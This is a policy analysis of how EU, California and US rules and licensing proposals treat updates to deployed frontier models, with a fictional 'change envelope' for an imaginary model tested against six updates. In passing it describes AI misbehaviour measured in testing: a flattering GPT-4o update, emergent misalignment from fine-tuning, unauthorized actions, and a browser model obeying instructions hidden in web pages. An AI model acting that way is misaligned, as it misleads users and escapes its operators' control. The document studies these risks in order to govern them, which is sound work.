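Article 43(4), the AI Act's rule on planned changes, doesn't apply to general-purpose models, so the requirements for an update depend largely on whether it creates a new model that needs its own first assessment. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it usually doesn't. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes anything the same developer does to the model afterwards. The developer must assess risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

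This definition prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it also means that an update doesn't automatically get a full assessment, however many came before it. For signatories, any requirement for one has to come from Measure 7.6. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025, into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. Under the same definition, a developer that keeps post-training a model from early 2025 apparently gets the extra time for the newest version.

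The Commission treats outside companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

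The fine-tuning runs that cause emergent misalignment use far less compute than the draft threshold, and the final threshold for these models is about a thousand times higher. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as forward-looking.

A high threshold makes sense for a small company that adapts a model to its own documents, since a full assessment would cost more than the product. Under the Commission's reasoning, the duties move to the outside company when the change is so large that the original developer can't reasonably foresee its effect on risk. This implies that the original developer is still responsible for foreseeing the effects of smaller changes, and the code does require safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks.

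When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who made the change, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would keep the weights in that arrangement, so an envelope should probably treat the fine-tuning service as part of the developer's product.

### Enforcement so far

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release as well as after. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Developers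 that don't sign may get more requests for information, including about changes they make to a model after release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the rules faced their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

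The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Future Society estimated that developers released hundreds of updates in 2024, too many for 36 people to review each one in any depth. They could check a sample, and the threat of a fine gives developers some reason to be careful with the rest. But developers can argue over whether "materially" applies to any update short of an obvious jump.

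### California's "substantially modified" model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any such developer "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) must publish a transparency report at or before release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

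There seems to be no official definition of "substantially modified". Instead, the statute requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report. The developer therefore sets its own criteria, as it does in its safety policy, but is now legally required to publish and follow them.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, it argued that the model was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, the developer of a new model trained above the compute threshold has to publish a report whether or not it thinks the model is at the frontier. But for a modified version of an existing model, the developer's own definition of a substantial modification determines whether a report is required, and a definition based on capability would exclude an update that only weakened refusals.

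California could tighten this, but slowly. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions of covered developers every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. It would also be a sensible body to propose a definition of "substantially modified". An earlier version of the bill offered a quicker route by letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but late amendments removed that power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

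Critics of SB 53 focus on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. For example, someone outside the company would have to notice that a model had changed before the state could catch an unreported update.

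*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favorable. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. But it also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the verification system exists yet. The report treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the state's main early choices, and for updates it is probably the most important one. If a framework defines "substantially modified" with test scores, an inspector can check whether an update meets the definition.

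New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach to California's SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues credit with inspiring both states' frameworks. While the RAISE Act was still a bill, a spokesman for its sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that reportable incidents could include ones that hadn't yet led to harm. California's late amendments, by contrast, had limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. The broader rule would be better for catching bad updates because it could cover a faulty version that a developer withdraws before it causes harm.

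### The June 2026 executive order

Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which sets up a voluntary review, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. General release usually follows that partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

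The order gave agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a covered model (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The government hasn't published the framework or any rule on whether a later version of a covered model gets its own review.

If only new models qualify for review, a developer could submit a modest model and then improve its hacking ability through post-training without another review. If every version of a covered model qualifies, a developer that updates monthly and always allows the full 30 days would have a version under review almost continuously. An envelope would suit this situation because the government could review the first version in full and agree on a hacking score below which later versions don't need to come back. But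 if the score were classified, the developer might not be able to tell how close its model was to the limit.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks reputational harm and closer national security scrutiny. The government also has stronger tools, such as the Commerce Department's restriction on foreign users, which led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline less than two weeks after the order.

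### One coding update under all three

Suppose a developer trains its deployed model on programming tasks for two weeks using reinforcement learning. The model's coding score rises from 60% to 66%, and its score on 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, rises from 34% to 38%. Under the developer's Model Report, the finding on hacking no longer holds if the hacking score reaches 40%.

The developer shouldn't use the "similarly safe" exemption here, because the code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, and better programming is a plausible cause of better hacking. A four-point rise on that hacking suite would still happen by chance about one time in eight if the model's ability hadn't changed. Losing the exemption doesn't by itself require a full assessment, and the table shows how much the outcome depends on three more points.

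| Rules | Hacking score of 38% | Hacking score of 41% |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Release after light tests, and include the update in the next six-monthly report | Full assessment with outside evaluators before release, then an updated report to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Public report only if the update meets the developer's own definition of a substantial modification | Same, unless that definition uses the hacking score |
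| US order | Voluntary review, with no published rule for later versions | Same, unless the score crosses the classified threshold |

At 38%, the developer could lawfully release the update in all three places without a regulator seeing any of its results. At 41%, the EU code would delay the release by about a month. This gives the developer a strong reason to set its condition at 50% from the start, or to leave out a number. The AI Office can read and challenge the condition, so the first Model Report is its best chance to influence all later updates.

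The same run might make the model more flattering, as the April 2025 changes did to GPT-4o. The US order concerns hacking, and SB 53's catastrophic risks start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The EU code includes public mental health among the examples developers must consider when they list their risks. A developer that had listed it would have to check whether the update undermined its finding on that risk. But a developer could also have decided at the start that public mental health didn't qualify as a systemic risk, since it isn't one of the four that every signatory must assess (weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation).

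## How licensing and pre-approval proposals treat updates

Today a developer can release most updates in the EU or the US without prior approval. Several proposals since 2023 would require a license or an approval before a frontier model reaches the public, but they cover the first release in much more detail than later versions.

### What the main proposals say

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an influential early case for licensing. A developer would need a government license to deploy a new frontier model widely, and would have to keep following a set of safety standards to retain it. The developer might also need a license to develop such a model, since someone could steal it or the company could use it internally before any public release.

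Under the suggested standards, the developer would repeat a lightweight risk assessment about every three months and before any "large" update. If the result put the model in a different risk class, the developer would promptly change the safeguards. The developer would also need the legal and technical ability to roll the model back at short notice. Outside experts would be able to quickly assess proposed changes before they took effect.

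A footnote acknowledges that "large" needs a more precise definition. Later rules mostly use "material" or "substantial" instead, usually without a numerical threshold. Anthropic used the three-month interval in its first safety policy, also from 2023, and lengthened it a year later.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. They reserved it for activities where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. That evidence is much stronger now that OpenAI has rated one of its models Critical in cybersecurity.

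Two other works from this period took the FDA as their model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended approval gates for general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023), with evaluations continuing after release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubted that drug approval could simply be copied, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Unlike a drug, whose molecule stays the same, a frontier model can change several times a year under one name.

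Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations*, the bill's final text would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment can take more than 20 million times fewer operations.

The threshold also applied to each fine-tune separately. Four successive runs of 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations add up to 1.16 × 10²⁶, more than the bill's 10²⁶ threshold for a new model, but none would have reached the fine-tuning threshold alone. A state agency could have adjusted the compute figure, but the $10 million figure was fixed in the statute. As computing got cheaper, the definition would have excluded larger and larger fine-tunes.

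In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require anyone deploying a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill an exciting step, with only "a handful of small issues".

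The bill would make testing a condition of deployment, but it sets no pass mark and would not require approval. The department would test a system and report the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated could deploy even if the report was bad.

The bill has no rule for updates after release. Anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system counts as its developer, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Since a developer complies by taking part in the department's program, a new version would need new tests only if the program required them, and the department could require them for every version or for none. The bill does order a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, including licensing requirements, and that plan could include a rule for updates.

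The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). After the pause, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter, and it would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The bill would therefore license both the company and the model. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

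In their one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise "model review processes" and monitoring at all stages of a system's lifecycle, but they don't say whether approval of one version covers the next. This matters most during the pause, because a fine-tune that fixes a jailbreak in an existing model is development in the ordinary sense of the word, and forbidding it would leave people using the flawed version. An exemption for changes that only restrict a model would solve the problem.

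The bill also bans any system that shows one or more of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' description of current models, the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier labs are developing today. The sponsors may accept that result, since they want the labs to stop.

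No approval could cover an updated version that had any of the listed traits, so the list would set an absolute limit on updates. An envelope can include such a limit if someone can test for it. But Anthropic has struggled for years to measure whether AI is greatly accelerating its research.

The ban also covers possession, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A developer whose tests found a listed trait in an unreleased update would already possess an illegal system, which could discourage careful testing. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the developer could presumably report the trait and repair the model. The law would need to protect a developer that did this promptly.

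### The work of reviewing every version

The changelog study gives a rough idea of how much work an approval rule would create. It found 143 updates from five developers in 16 months. If each had needed a 30-day review, the average number of reviews under way at any time would have been the monthly number of updates multiplied by the length of a review in months:

*(143 / 16) × (30 / 30.4) ≈ 8.8*

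If each review took four people full time, nine reviews would occupy 36 people, the entire staff of the EU's evaluation unit when its powers took effect in August 2026.

At 300 updates a year, about 25 reviews would be under way at once. This estimate assumes that the changelogs are complete, which they aren't, that reviewers would examine everything in them, including changes like a new phone app, and that there are only five developers to review.

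The calculation also assumes that updates arrive evenly, which they don't. If they came at random, 14 or more reviews would be under way about 6% of the time, so the office would need spare staff or a queue. Reviews might also take less than 30 days when little has changed. Developers would respond to the rule too, most likely by combining several changes into one submission, which would make reviews fewer but harder.

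In the same data, each company averaged one update every 17 days, so it would have nearly two in review at any time, and the later one would often be built on a version the regulator had not yet approved. If the regulator made companies wait for each decision before submitting the next update, a company that now ships about 21 updates a year could ship 12.

### Five possible rules

The best argument for requiring approval of every version is that nobody has to guess which updates matter. Training on a few thousand examples of bad car advice can make a model broadly misaligned, and under this rule a reviewer would see that change even if nobody had recognized the risk in advance. The rule also takes the decision away from the company that earns money from the release.

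The weak point of approving updates case by case is the workload. An overloaded office either delays everything, including fixes, or approves updates after a quick look. Anderljung and colleagues warn that companies can capture a regulator that lacks expertise, and an office deciding nine cases a month would rely heavily on the developers' own accounts. Bundling updates would do further harm, because a developer that ships ten changes together can't easily tell which one caused a problem.

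One option is to require approval only for material changes, which sends reviewers to the updates most likely to matter. This approach is familiar because device makers without a change plan already work under a similar rule. The EU's code of practice also has a similar test, although the developer does the assessment itself.

Someone has to decide whether an update is material before the review that would establish it, and that person usually works for the developer. The definition of "material" also determines how much work the rule saves. By The Future Society's count, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, and reviewing all of those would still mean about five reviews running at once. A definition that covered one update in ten would bring that number below one, but it would probably miss the bad car advice.

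Under a notify-and-wait rule, the developer tells the regulator about every update and can release it after a fixed period unless the regulator objects. US medical device law has a similar rule for certain manufacturing changes, with a 30-day notice. The main advantage of this approach is that a backlog at the regulator doesn't stop releases. The regulator can also choose which updates to examine, which it can't do if developers sort the updates themselves.

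But silence could mean that an expert reviewed the update and found nothing wrong, or that nobody opened the file, and customers will tend to assume the former. The waiting period also delays safety fixes as much as any other change. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and a ten-day wait would have kept the flaws open for nine more days. The rule would need an emergency exception for safety fixes.

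A *change envelope* approves classes of change in advance. It is the only one of the five rules to set the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so the developer knows beforehand what it has to do.

The weakness of a pre-authorized change plan is that it depends on anticipating how updates could go wrong. An update that caused harm nobody had thought to test for, as the one that made GPT-4o flatter users did, would be released with the regulator's approval.

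Anthropic suggests a version of this idea in a footnote to its current Responsible Scaling Policy, where a developer might provide one analysis covering "a broad category of models" instead of one for each release. The company recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. Governments could do this by law, and until they do, auditors or standards bodies could do it by agreement.

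The footnote doesn't specify how broad a category could be or what would take a model out of it. Those details determine whether the proposal is a change envelope or a blanket permit. A reviewer can check whether a model fits a category such as "every model from this pre-training run, behind these classifiers, that solves under 40% of these hacking tasks," but "models no riskier than our current ones" is too vague to check.

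If a shared analysis covers ten releases and its central claim is wrong, it is wrong for all ten. But correcting the claim once corrects it for every release.

One option is to license the developer instead of the model. Anderljung and colleagues mention it in a footnote, and the charter in the Sanders and Casar bill is an example. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for regulating companies rather than models. They would apply rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, but they take no position on whether those rules should include a license.

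The case for regulating companies instead of individual models applies well to updates. Rules that apply to models above a compute threshold need an exact definition of training compute, and any definition is open to dispute. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic training data or to rerun a failed training stage. If a model keeps learning from its users, they would also have to decide whether all the computing spent on serving those users counts as training. A rule about companies can skip these questions. It can also cover matters that belong to no particular model, such as whether an employee could sabotage the company's internal systems. The United States regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly. Only about five to ten American firms develop frontier AI.

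A good company can still release a bad update. OpenAI would presumably have held a license in April 2025, and its update to GPT-4o would still have made the model flatter users. Withdrawing the license would have cut off hundreds of millions of users over a fault that the company fixed within days, and a regulator whose only penalty is that severe will rarely use it. Anderljung and colleagues describe smaller penalties from financial regulation, including fines, published findings and bans on individuals running companies.

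The table applies the five rules to the same 143 updates. The review lengths are illustrative, and a license review would take far more work than checking a notice.

| Rule | Assumed review | Reviews under way at once |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every version | 30 days for each update | About 9 |
| Approve only material changes | 30 days for 61% of updates | About 5 |
| Notify and wait | 10 days for each notice | About 3 |
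| Approve classes in advance | 90 days per developer each year, plus 30 days for one update in ten | About 2 |
| License the developer | 180 days per developer every three years | About 1 |

### Delay and small steps

Critics of pre-approval say it would slow useful updates as well as dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that regulation could burden research on reliability and safety and so worsen the problems it is meant to solve. They also note that regulation can strengthen large companies, because a start-up is less able to withstand a month's delay or fund a compliance department.

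The harm from a review delay depends on the update. If reviews run in parallel, a 30-day review delays each improvement by a month without reducing the number of improvements. That delay matters little when the update makes a model write slightly better emails, but it matters a lot when the update is a classifier that blocks a jailbreak already in use. Exempting changes that only tighten safeguards would therefore answer much of the objection to delay.

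The worry about competition remains. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A month's wait for each update is much milder than a pause, but a developer could still lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait. That risk is smaller under a rule that lets developers release most updates based on their own tests.

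The opposite complaint is that a light rule lets large gains through in small steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan provide the best evidence for this, although they use it to argue against compute thresholds. When lawmakers first proposed those thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10–20% and expected that share to grow. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics.

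More of the progress in AI now comes from work that developers do on models they have already released. A rule that required approval for each new pre-training run, but only a notice for everything after it, would have covered most of the gains in capability in 2023. It would miss more of them every year, even if developers weren't trying to evade it.

Comparing each update with the last approved version addresses small changes that add up on a test the regulator already uses. It is less effective for gains in a subject that no test covers, which is another reason to give approvals an expiry date.

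A regulator with a few dozen staff would probably have to combine these rules. It could license the handful of companies at the frontier, approve their classes of change in advance, and require a short notice of every update, with no waiting period for updates in an approved class. Reading nine notices a month would take little staff time, and the notices would also show how many updates there are, which outsiders currently have to estimate from changelogs.

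## A sample envelope and six updates run through it

A reviewer who approved classes of change in advance would need a document to sign. The sample below is for Heron 1, an imaginary model that its developer runs on its own servers. Its test results are also fictional, but the limits are close to what real tests have shown to be achievable.

### The envelope for Heron 1

1. Baseline: Heron 1 as fully assessed in January 2027, including its weights, system prompt, classifiers, scaffolding, tools and default settings. The developer publishes a hash of each and keeps a working copy.
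2. Risks covered: help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, weakened safeguards, deception, unauthorized actions and flattery. The approval covers nothing else, including the quality of medical, legal or financial advice.
3. Permitted changes: new restrictions (under the emergency rule, with tests due in 21 days), edits to prompts and settings, loosened safeguards, and small changes to the weights. Anything else gets a full assessment.
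4. Limits: 10²⁴ operations of training per update and 5 × 10²⁴ in total, compared with 10²⁶ for Heron 1 itself. Customers may use up to 25 million tokens per task and teams of 20 agents. The permitted tools are web search, file reading and a code sandbox with no internet access.
5. Signatures: the head of safety and the release manager sign every update, and neither reports to the person in charge of growth. An outside reviewer signs the envelope and every loosened safeguard.
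6. Log: the declared scope and expected effect of each update, written before training, then every candidate tested, all results, the signatures and the release time.
7. Stop conditions: each update first goes to 5% of users for three days, except for emergency restrictions. The developer restores the old version if a pass mark fails in use or someone credibly reports a serious injury. Any of five named testers can delay a release for a week.
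8. Expiry: July 15, 2027, six months after signing. Until then the developer may tighten these limits but not loosen them.

| Test | Pass mark | Which updates take it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hacking tasks, five attempts each, 50 million tokens per attempt, safeguards off | Score below 40%, and no more than five newly solved tasks | Weights |
| Short biology and AI research tests | No score above its alert line | Weights |
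| 2,000 dangerous biology requests | 95% confidence that under 1% get a harmful answer | Weights, loosened safeguards |
| 200 hours of attacks by outside testers | No universal jailbreak | Loosened safeguards |
| Classifier running on live traffic without blocking | Would block at most 0.1% of requests | Loosened safeguards |
| 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous | At most 3% refused | Weights, prompts and settings |
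| 2,000 conversations for each covered behavior | 95% confidence that flattery rises by under 2 points, and deception and unauthorized actions by under 1 | Weights, prompts and settings |
| 5,000 coding attempts | 95% confidence that the score falls by under 3 points | Weights, prompts and settings |
| Leakage outside the declared scope | Under 5% | Weights |

The hacking test would cost about $10,000, based on AISI's average cost per long run. If a score of 50% is dangerous, the 40% alert line leaves a margin of about six points for chance and four for weak elicitation.

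A task counts as newly solved if Heron 1 failed all five attempts and the update succeeds at least twice. McFadyen and colleagues also require two successes before they count a task as within a model's reach, to rule out luck. Luck can still affect the count. If Heron 1 has a one-in-ten chance on each of 40 hard tasks, an unchanged model would appear to have solved about two new ones, and more than five only about 1% of the time.

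An answer to a biology request counts as harmful if it is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer, the standard that Cunningham and colleagues used. The four testers who found universal jailbreaks in the group's older system needed 27 hours on average, and the only universal jailbreak of its replacement took 100 hours, so a 200-hour test is demanding but practical.

The envelope limits blocking because a broad classifier makes the model less useful to ordinary users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 rerouted roughly 8% of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions, to a weaker model.

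The envelope bans loosening limits because developers often revise their own. *Silent Revision* reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which shows revisions to risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026. The envelope's log records an expected effect because, under the EU's exemption for predetermined changes, a provider defines the permitted changes and the expected shifts in performance in advance (*Update Opacity*, 2026).

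The outside reviewer would have to meet the conditions in Anthropic's current policy. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the developer or get all of its income from that developer and similar companies.

### A retrained safety classifier

The developer retrains its biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. This loosens a safeguard, so the emergency rule doesn't apply, and the update goes through the three safeguard tests.

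The new classifier would block 0.07% of live requests, down from 0.40%, and the testers find no universal jailbreak. Of the 2,000 dangerous requests, 12 get a harmful answer, compared with 6 under the old classifier. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.97%, so the update passes, but it would have failed with 13 harmful answers.

This is a hard verdict because the number of harmful answers doubled. The same update would fail if the envelope had instead limited the *change*, by requiring 95% confidence that the new classifier lets through at most 0.5 points more than the old one. The measured difference is 0.3 points, but it could plausibly be as large as 0.65.

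The limit on the total is probably better, because it stays fixed however many times the developer retrains the classifier. But neither limit distinguishes a vague answer from a usable protocol. The outside reviewer has to sign this update and can read all 12 answers in an afternoon. If any answer would really help someone make a weapon, the reviewer should refuse to sign, whatever the percentage.

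### A refusal fine-tune

Testers find that with the classifiers off, Heron 1 helps people evade DNA synthesis companies' screening. The classifiers still catch these requests, so there is no emergency. The developer fine-tunes the model on 3,000 examples of refusals and declares the scope of the change as requests about ordering DNA. The run uses very little compute, but it changes the weights, so the updated model must go through every test in the table except the two that apply only to loosened safeguards.

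The first candidate refuses all 300 dangerous requests that the developer set aside. But it fails both tests, because it also refuses 4.4% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2.1%, and its leakage is 8.7%.

For the second candidate, the developer adds harmless biology questions to the training data and anchors the model to its old answers. This version refuses 297 of the 300 dangerous requests and 2.6% of the harmless questions. Its leakage is 2.4%, and the developer can certify that this is below 5% after testing about 1,500 inputs. It passes the other tests too, so the developer can release it.

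The developer had declared in advance that it would test two candidates, and it split the leakage test's error allowance between them. Both go in the log. It could also have screened out the first candidate with less work. Before the formal test, Usama and Qadir used the developer's own prompts to calculate a ceiling on leakage. Of the 99 updates with a ceiling below 10%, 93 leaked less than 5%.

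### A one-line prompt edit

Users complain that Heron 1 is long-winded, so an employee adds "Answer in as few words as the question allows" to the system prompt. This edit requires the tests for prompts and settings. Coding accuracy goes from 60.0% to 59.6%, and 5,000 attempts are enough to rule out a three-point fall. Flattery drops slightly, and refusals don't change. During the three-day trial, users rate the shorter answers higher. Both employees sign, and the edit goes out.

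The edit also does harm. When people ask whether they can take two medicines together, the model still gives correct doses but omits more warnings. The share of answers that mention a serious interaction where one exists has fallen from 92% to 71%. If users ask 100,000 questions a day about medicines that interact seriously, 21,000 more answers a day lack a warning the person needed.

The developer followed the envelope, which doesn't cover the quality of medical advice. The trial didn't catch the problem because users who never got a warning didn't know to complain. Three weeks later, a pharmacist reported a patient who had ended up in the hospital. That met a stop condition, and the developer could use the log to find which edit to undo.

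A medical test set would have caught this, and the developer can add one immediately because new tests only tighten the envelope. But a brevity rule could also shorten a warning about a tax deadline or a gas leak, and no list of tests will cover every subject.

### A short reinforcement learning run for coding

The developer trains the model on programming tasks with checkable answers, using 6 × 10²³ operations, which is within the compute limit. Because this update changes the weights, the developer runs the same tests on it as on the refusal fine-tune.

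Coding accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. Leakage is 1.4%, about what Usama and Qadir measured on multiple-choice questions for this kind of training. But in their runs, the training also changed the substance of roughly one in ten short factual answers, compared with about one in twenty from re-batching alone. So the leakage result is only weak evidence that Heron 1's written answers are unaffected.

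The hacking score rises from 33% to 38%, two points under the alert line. But the updated model solves 11 tasks that Heron 1 never solved, and the limit is five, so the update goes to a full assessment, which will probably take a month.

The developer can fairly object that the score is below the line, the harmless coding gain is large, and the result depends on which hard tasks happened to be in the suite. If the limit had been 12 new tasks, or if the envelope had used only the 40% line, the developer could have released the update that week.

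The stricter rule is still worth having. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably. An average over 200 tasks can hide gains on harder tasks, which matter most to someone attacking a well-defended target. If the full assessment finds nothing alarming, the developer can propose a higher limit when the envelope comes up for renewal.

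### A tenfold rise in the default reasoning budget

Heron 1 stops after 2 million tokens by default, and the developer wants to raise this limit to 20 million. Customers could already choose a limit of up to 25 million, but the default matters because few people change it. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, most users kept the new setting even though the company added notices about it.

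This is a settings change. The hacking test doesn't apply because the developer already ran it on Heron 1 at 50 million tokens. In that run, the model scored 21% at 2 million tokens, 30% at 20 million and 33% at 50 million, all below the alert line. The developer reruns the behavior tests at the new budget because a longer run gives the model more chances to overstep. Unauthorized actions rise from 0.7% of conversations to 1.1%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the increase is under one percentage point, so the update passes.

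The developer's misuse alarm flags accounts that use 100 million tokens a day on tasks that look like hacking. Reaching that total took 50 tasks at the old default but takes five at the new one, so ordinary security teams will set off the alarm in a morning of normal work. Before releasing the change, the developer should make the alarm count tasks as well as tokens.

A cap of 10 million tokens per task would have reversed the result and required a month's assessment of an ability that customers already had. The cap still needs to expire with the rest of the envelope. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve the same hacking tasks with fewer tokens, so each change to the weights will let the model do more with 25 million tokens.

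### A new browser tool

The developer wants Heron 1 to operate a web browser, including logging in to sites and submitting forms. The browser isn't on the list of permitted tools, and it lets the model do things it couldn't do before, so the update gets a full assessment. The developer can classify it this way without running a test.

The developer runs the short tests anyway. The hacking score is 34%, one point above the baseline, and all the other results are within their limits. In 500 further trials, researchers hide instructions in web pages, and the model obeys them 23 times. The envelope has no pass mark for this test. When the developer wrote the envelope, the model could read a malicious page, but the page couldn't make it use someone's bank account.

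A broader envelope that allowed any tool as long as the hacking score stayed below 40% would have allowed the browser, even with a flaw like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. At renewal, the developer could ask to add a browser class with its own test for hidden instructions.

### The results

| Update | Class | Deciding result | Verdict | Limit that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Loosened safeguard | 12 harmful answers in 2,000 | Release, if the reviewer signs | At most half a point worse than the old classifier |
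| Refusal fine-tune | Weights | Leakage of 8.7%, then 2.4% | Reject the first version, release the second | Leakage limit of 2% |
| Prompt edit | Prompts and settings | Passes everything | Release, then undo after harm | A test of medical warnings |
| Coding run | Weights | 11 newly solved hacking tasks | Full assessment | Only the 40% alert line |
| Reasoning budget | Prompts and settings | Already tested at 50 million tokens | Release after changing the alarm | Cap of 10 million tokens |
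| Browser tool | Outside the envelope | Not a permitted tool | Full assessment | Any tool allowed below the alert line |

### A reviewer's checklist

- Check that the approved version still runs and that its hashes match the record, including those for the prompt, settings and safeguards.
- Confirm that the developer wrote the scope, expected effect and pass marks before it saw any results.
- Put the update in its class by what it changes, and ignore what the developer calls it.
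- Compare it with the last fully assessed version as well as the previous release.
- Find out how many candidates the developer tested and look at the failures.
- Make sure the hacking tests used at least the largest budget that customers can get, with the safeguards off.
- Look for small groups of requests that an average could hide, and ask for separate results.
- Read every harmful answer that got past a loosened safeguard.
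- Work out which pass mark the update came closest to failing, and why the developer chose that number.
- Name one harm that no test covers and ask who would notice it first.
- Check the expiry date, and ask whether anyone has changed a limit since signing.
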